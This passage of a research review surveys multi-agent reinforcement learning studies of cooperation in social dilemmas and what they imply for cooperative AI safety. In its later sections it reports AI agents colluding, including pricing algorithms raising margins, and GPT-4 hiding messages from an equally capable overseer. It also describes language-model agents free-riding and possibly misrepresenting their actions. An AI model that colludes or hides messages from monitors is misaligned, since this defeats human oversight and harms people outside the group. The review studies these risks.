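The learned measure is restricted to symmetric games, because an imitator judges its own actions with a network trained on the innovator's. This makes sense only if both have the same actions, observations and payoffs. Even in Coins, a two-player game, the method needed an adjustment. Each player owns one colour of coin, and picking up any coin earns 1 point, but the owner of that colour loses 2 points if the other player takes it. Because the players own different colours, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the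 innovator's observations before their method could work.

In Coins, both kinds of imitator did better than selfish agents but fell short of the nearly perfect cooperation that other researchers had reported for a planning-based tit-for-tat. That method first trains one fully cooperative and one fully selfish policy. During play, it simulates the future to judge whether the partner has defected, and switches policy accordingly. Eccles and colleagues think it does better because such a sharp response is easier to learn from. But it needs a model of the game good enough to simulate and a clear definition of full cooperation, whereas in Cleanup many divisions of labour would serve the group equally well.

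### Mixing preferences within a population

A population of imitators and innovators has two fixed roles. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead varied one preference by degrees. Hughes was a co-author. They used Social Value Orientation, a measure from social psychology of how a person likes to divide rewards between themselves and others. For an agent with reward $r_i$, in a group where the others average $\bar r_{-i}$, the reward angle and the agent's utility are

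$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\rvert.$$

Here $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is the agent's target angle and $w$ is the weight on deviations from it. A target of 0° means the agent gets all the reward. At 45° the others average the same reward as the agent, at 75° they average about 3.7 times as much, and at 90° they get all of it. Like inequity aversion, this method requires agents to see each other's rewards.

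McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at random for each episode. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, where a patch never regrows once its last apple is gone. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in mixed populations varied around an average, with a standard deviation of 5.6° to 11.3°.

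| Population | Average target | Collective return in HarvestPatch | Collective return in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 587.6 | −9.9 |
| Uniform | 45° | 665.9 | 1.1 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,552.7 | 563.8 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764.1 | 6.3 |
| Mixed | 60° | 860.9 | 318.5 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,167.9 | 1,938.5 |

In Cleanup, mixed populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much as uniform populations at 90°, but in HarvestPatch the uniform 90° populations earned more. Rewards within the uniform 90° populations were very unequal in both games. Some agents had to eat the apples even though every agent preferred that the others have them, and a few specialized in eating while most worked for the group. On a scale where 1 is perfect equality, the uniform 90° populations scored 0.41 in Cleanup and the mixed 75° populations scored 0.87.

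The variety may not explain the result, because the comparison also changes the average target from 90° to 75°. An agent at 75° still aims for some reward of its own, which might be enough to prevent this extreme specialization. McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°, so their data can't separate the two explanations. They trained both kinds of population only at an average of 45°. There, the mixed populations did slightly better in both games, but the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup.

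McKee and colleagues' other analyses add only a little evidence. Median return was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup), but these figures pool populations with different average targets. Among mixed populations with a high average target, a wider spread of targets was associated with higher median returns in HarvestPatch. They found no significant such effect in Cleanup, the game with the most striking result. They did show that the preference shapes behaviour. In a mixed population, agents with higher targets cleaned more, and they left for the river more often while they could still see apples.

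A mixed population may be more useful as a set of training partners. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues trained agents with different targets, then trained a selfish agent to do as well as it could against them. In games resembling Chicken and Stag Hunt, which have more than one stable outcome, the selfish agent learned to adapt to its partner and coped better with some new partners. In a game resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to play the same way with every partner and did poorly with new ones.

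### Reputation, and a test with people

Until this point, nobody had checked whether people behave in Cleanup as the agents do. Researchers can't change a person's sense of fairness for an experiment, but they can control whether players can identify one another. Hughes and colleagues therefore studied reputation in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2025), which revises an account of the same experiment by McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021).

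The 120 participants, with an average age of 21.5, played in groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half the groups started with each condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players looked alike and participants saw only their own bar. Their pay depended on their score. They could fine each other, and each fine took 4 points from the player who issued it and 40 from the target.

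Hughes and colleagues trained 120 agents for each condition, giving them the game reward plus

$$r_{\text{int}} = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}}, 0) - \beta\max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar c, 0),$$

where $c_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own recent cleaning and $\bar c$ is the group's average. This is close to inequity aversion, but it compares work instead of income. With $\alpha$ around 2.7 and $\beta$ around 0.18, cleaning less than average costs an agent fifteen times as much as cleaning more than average by the same amount. In the anonymous condition, Hughes and colleagues added heavy noise to what the agents saw of each other's cleaning.

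| Average per episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group score | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The scores of people and agents aren't directly comparable, because people played longer episodes with faster-growing apples. Among both people and agents, identifiable groups cleaned more, earned more, took turns more and were less inclined to divide the river into territories. All these differences were statistically significant.

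Hughes and colleagues conclude that anonymity destroys cooperation. This conclusion fits the agents better than the human players, whose anonymous groups still earned 80 percent as much as identifiable ones. The rules may partly explain the human result. In the version people played, someone who cleaned while the other four did not collected about 150 apples, whereas each player collected about 110 when nobody cleaned much. Even a selfish player therefore had reason to do some cleaning if the others did not.

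The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate strictly. If each player were equally likely to make each trip, regardless of who had gone before, the score would average about 0.59. Agents scored 0.75, well above that average, and people scored 0.62, only slightly above it. Chance would produce a lower score in groups where some members rarely clean, so people may have rotated more than this comparison suggests. Turn-taking statistically accounted for 29 percent of the identifiable groups' advantage among people and 47 percent among agents.

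Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than dividing the river into territories. A player in the orchard who sees a cleaner come back can learn that apples will soon run short unless someone else goes. But five players exploring at random will almost never each stay in a separate part of the river.

### What the match can show about motives

The results from the agents show that a concern for reputation, as modelled here, is enough to produce these patterns in Cleanup, but not that people have the same concern, because a different motive could lead to the same behaviour. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the only kind of model that fits, or that reputation necessarily underlies human cooperation in the game. The 2021 version made a stronger claim, presenting the model as accurately predicting how human groups would coordinate.

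The effect of anonymity on the agents was also close to built in, because their motive depends on comparing their cleaning with other players', and the anonymous condition blurred that comparison. The match in turn-taking is more impressive, since the reward has no term for it, but the human effect there was small. The agents learned their behaviour over 100 million training steps each, while the human groups showed no significant improvement between their first and last episodes in either condition, so people seem to have arrived with their way of cooperating.

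The participants' own answers give some support to the reputation account. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.03 for the identifiable condition and 1.82 for the anonymous one. But they answered after playing both conditions, so they may have guessed the purpose of the experiment.

Hughes and colleagues argue that the earlier motives, including inequity aversion and reciprocity, would not predict an effect of anonymity, since none of them depends on knowing who is who. But besides hiding identities, the experiment removed the bars showing how much others had cleaned, so people who clean only if others do would have had less information to act on. Players could also more easily fine a persistent free-rider whom they could recognize.

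Showing anonymous players the group's average cleaning on screen could separate these explanations. The model's formula uses only that average, not players' names, so agents with this motive should cooperate again, while people who mainly care about being recognized should not.

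## What the work offers AI safety, 2020–2026

The 2018 papers used learning agents mainly to study how cooperation arises. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a paper led by Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford, Hughes and several of his co-authors on those papers argued that AI systems would themselves need to cooperate, because they would soon be acting for many different people. They proposed a field called cooperative AI, which would study how people and machines can improve their joint welfare.

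### Why obedient agents can still do harm together

Most AI alignment research tries to make one machine pursue what one person intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this vertical coordination, because the person's wishes take priority. Horizontal coordination involves two or more people whose wishes all count, and it remains a problem even if every machine obeys its owner. If five fishing companies each instruct an agent to maximize the company's catch, the agents can empty the fishery by following their instructions. Similarly, the selfish agents in Cleanup each pursued their own score while the river filled with waste.

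Social dilemmas belong to the horizontal problem. Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the players' interests agree, from teams with a single goal to contests such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Social dilemmas lie in between, in a middle ground that Dafoe and colleagues thought AI researchers had neglected. Work on pure contests received 10 to 15 percent of machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent research, compared with 2 percent in economics.

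"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020) identifies four things that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, talking doesn't help, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. But if one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other has to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it cooperates.

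The 2020 Cooperative AI agenda takes each agent's basic preferences as given and looks for arrangements that let the agents do better together, whereas the 2018 experiments on inequity aversion changed the preferences themselves. Reciprocity and reputation are closer to the 2020 agenda, since a selfish agent can have good reason to cooperate when others respond to what it does.

### Conflict and collusion

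Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the argument more directly in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They write that aligning each agent with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Hughes is one of the report's 44 authors and is listed as a major contributor, though the report notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

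The report distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents may collude, cooperating where people don't want them to. Conflict here means any outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. In a low-stakes example, an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, at the expense of the restaurants and other diners.

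Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to get better at coordinating on shared goals as they become more capable. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from the agents' interests, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

Collusion has already appeared in simpler systems. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, which raised profit margins by 28 percent in markets with two competing stations. Collusion could also undermine safety methods in which one AI system checks another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time.

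In their report, Hammond and colleagues cite inequity aversion and the influence reward as motives that improved cooperation among learning agents. They doubt that such motives can be used widely, because changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when independent, self-interested companies build the agents. A more practical option may be to change the training data or process so that models become less vengeful or less inclined to see every interaction as a contest. They accept that cooperation often depends on punishing defectors but consider vengefulness a crude way to do it. The envious agents in Harvest, for example, imposed wasteful fines.

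### Hughes's own statements

Most of Hughes's writing on safety is in papers with many authors. His abstract for a 2022 Cooperative AI Foundation seminar, *Cultural Evolution as a Cooperative AI Generating Algorithm*, states his own view more clearly. Cultural evolution is the process by which ideas and habits spread, change and survive as people learn from each other. Hughes credits it with the steady improvement of human communication, commitments and institutions. He calls it an "important, tractable and under-explored path" towards safe and generally capable cooperative AI.

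The abstract does not explain why this path would be safe. Hammond and colleagues treat the same kind of selection partly as a danger, because users and developers who keep the agents that outperform their rivals may select for aggression or deception. Whether cultural evolution produces cooperation depends on which behaviour gets copied.

Foresight Institute lists Hughes as an adviser to the Cooperative AI Foundation. His more recent public work also covers other subjects. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) describes a talk in which he argued that AI would move from solving problems to defining them. He does not present inequity aversion as a way to make deployed AI safe in any of these statements. The closest link between the 2018 motives and safety is the cautious passage in the Hammond report.

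### Cooperation across generations of language models

Hughes and the independent researcher Aron Vallinder tested cultural evolution on language models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). They had 12 copies of one model play the Donor Game. Each agent began with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs, and the donor in each pair gave away as much as it liked. The recipient received twice that amount. Donors and recipients swapped roles after each round. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor directly.

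Cooperation therefore had to depend on reputation. A donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. Each agent wrote a short strategy before the game. Afterwards, the richest six survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models.

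| Model | Average change in donations per generation (best run) | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment on resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | increase |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | large decrease |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | little change |

The last two columns come from a version in which donors could spend some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents used this option so often that they made their groups poorer, much as the fines did in Harvest.

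Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the agents' average final resources, which exaggerates differences in behaviour because the gains from giving compound. If everyone gives away everything, the average reaches 30,720 units. If everyone gives half each time, it reaches only about 394, and if nobody gives anything it stays at 10.

Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of the five runs without punishment. First-generation agents in those three runs gave 50, 53 and 54 percent on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs some minimum level of initial generosity to avoid sliding into mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold, especially when only three percentage points separate the lowest successful run from the highest failed one.

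Selection in this experiment favoured individuals with more resources. The same kind of selection had failed to produce cooperation in Cleanup when Wang and colleagues evolved individual preferences under random matching. Reputation probably explains the different result, because donors could withhold help from agents that had given little. When donors saw only the most recent donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents.

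These models are now old, and all the agents in a group used the same one. The experiment still shows that models given the same rules and prompts can develop very different norms, but not which part of their training caused the difference.

### Why some groups tip into defection

Hughes also co-authored a research agenda that could help explain such thresholds. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) propose combining multi-agent reinforcement learning with complex systems science, which studies how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts. Simulations like those in Cleanup are expensive, and chance affects them so much that their results are hard to interpret. Barfuss and colleagues want to replace the learning algorithm with equations that describe its average course. One version is

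$$X^i_{t+1}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,X^i_t(s,a)\,\exp\!\left(\eta^i\,\delta^i_t(s,a)\right),$$

where $X^i_t(s,a)$ is the probability that agent $i$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The term $\delta$ measures how much better or worse that action turns out than expected, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and $Z$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

Their example is a two-player public goods game with a prosperous state and a degraded one. Each defector adds 0.1 to the chance of collapse on each step, and a degraded environment has a 0.01 chance of recovering. The environment is degraded about 95 percent of the time if both players always defect and about 91 percent if only one does, so a lone cooperator achieves very little.

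A model this small lets researchers calculate the point at which a group shifts from one outcome to another. Barfuss and colleagues also want to know how intrinsic motives and reasoning about other minds affect learning, and whether the answers hold for large groups of different agents. The equations are a more natural fit for agents that learn by trial and error than for language models that read a strategy and then write their own, so they may need substantial changes to explain the Donor Game results.

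### Current models in Cleanup and Harvest

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), with Leibo as a co-author, combined new versions of both games with current language models. In OpenCleanup, agents have to discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. In OpenHarvest, an apple's value and regrowth rate depend on its colour and ripeness, under rules the agents also have to discover. Guo and colleagues used the 2018 definition of a social dilemma and checked both games with Schelling diagrams.

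They tested eight models in teams of five identical agents. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same hidden rules, and agents could carry written notes from one trial to the next. The agents saw only their own scores and could not talk to each other.

To see how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

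where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's cleaning. The result is 5 if all five do equal work and 1 if one agent does everything. If one does 60 percent and the others 10 percent each, it is 2.5.

This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4, the fall partly reflected a sensible division of labour, since their teams kept cleaning and earning a lot. But teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned and earned less in later trials. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

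In OpenHarvest, every team ran out of apples before the end of every trial. Claude's orchards lasted longest because its agents waited for apples to grow back. From the third trial on, however, almost all of these agents decided that restraint wouldn't benefit them, because the others would take the apples anyway. They had learned from experience both the rules of the game and how their companions behaved.

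Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning although it noticed that another agent never did. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. However, Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped limiting its harvest, and the orchard disappeared as quickly as it had with single-model teams of the other models.

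The contrast fits what the 2018 experiments suggested about the two games. A few willing cleaners can keep a river clean for everyone, but a harvester that leaves apples unpicked can't stop others from taking them. In 2018, the envious agent protected the orchard by fining the others. Guo and colleagues tested only three sets of hidden rules per game, so their ranking of the models is less certain than the general pattern. Some of the poor scores may also reflect trouble finding the right tools.

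Other researchers use language models to write the players' policies as computer programs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses this method in Cleanup, and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) extends it to a ten-player version, judging the programs partly by the group's total reward. A program that controls all ten players is closer to a plan for the group than to a player with interests of its own. Success with such a program would therefore be weak evidence of whether agents from competing companies would cooperate.

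### Can the motives carry over?

A language model has no equivalent of the guilt and envy weights that Hughes and colleagues set in 2018. Its behavior comes from its training text, its later training and its instructions. Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models, so they could add a reward for fairness. But neither the Donor Game study nor *OpenSocialJax* tested this, and a model that learned fairness in a small game might not apply it elsewhere. The 2026 models also free-rode and stripped orchards, so the games and the diagnosis have carried over to language models better than the remedy has.

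Inequity aversion also requires every agent to see what the others earn, which competing companies would rarely allow. Reputation requires less information. Donors in Vallinder and Hughes's game judged each other by past gifts, and agents in OpenCleanup could see who was cleaning nearby. But agents may have reason to hide or misrepresent their actions. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that cryptography and tamper-proof records could make some claims checkable without revealing everything. Those tools would help reputation systems more than they would help inequity-averse agents, which need to keep track of what everyone earns.

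Even with good information, a cooperative agent can be exploited. In 2018, guilty agents kept cleaning for selfish players, and Claude did much the same in the mixed OpenCleanup team. In the Donor Game, a donor can protect itself by withholding help from a single recipient. In OpenHarvest, an agent that gives up restraint protects its share but speeds up the loss of the orchard. Fines can target a free-rider there, although the Gemini agents showed how easily punishment becomes wasteful. Conditional commitments avoid that waste if agents can make them binding and check that others have done their part.

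Users may have a different complaint, that an agent concerned with equality is not working fully for them. The guilt weight that worked best in 2018 was so strong that an agent ahead of all the others would throw away some of its user's income to reduce its lead, and people who knew this probably wouldn't let it manage their money.

But users can all gain, as the groups in Cleanup did, if all their agents have the motive. Hammond and colleagues also cite a proof that, in some cases, telling agents to pursue objectives other than their users' real ones can leave every user at least as well off. Each user would still do best with a selfish agent among cooperative ones, so choosing an agent becomes another social dilemma. Solving it would take a rule or agreement that covers the users as well as the agents. An agent that cooperates only when others do is easier to reconcile with loyalty to its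 user, because its cooperation brings the user something in return.

Cooperation can also harm people outside the group. Cleanup and Harvest have no outsiders, so a higher collective return is an improvement. Among agents that set prices for competing firms, the same measure would rise if they formed a cartel. Dafoe and colleagues recognised this danger in 2020 but proposed that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate would usually do more good than harm. They argued that cooperation benefits those who take part, while improvements in the ability to threaten others tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They also pointed to the long historical trend towards larger cooperating groups.

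That argument depends on the improvements being widely shared. It is less reassuring if AI agents become much better at cooperating with each other than people are at supervising them. Vallinder and Hughes left open how to build agents that cooperate when this benefits society but refuse to collude against human laws or interests. Inequity aversion is not enough to separate these cases, because it depends only on the rewards of the players in the game.
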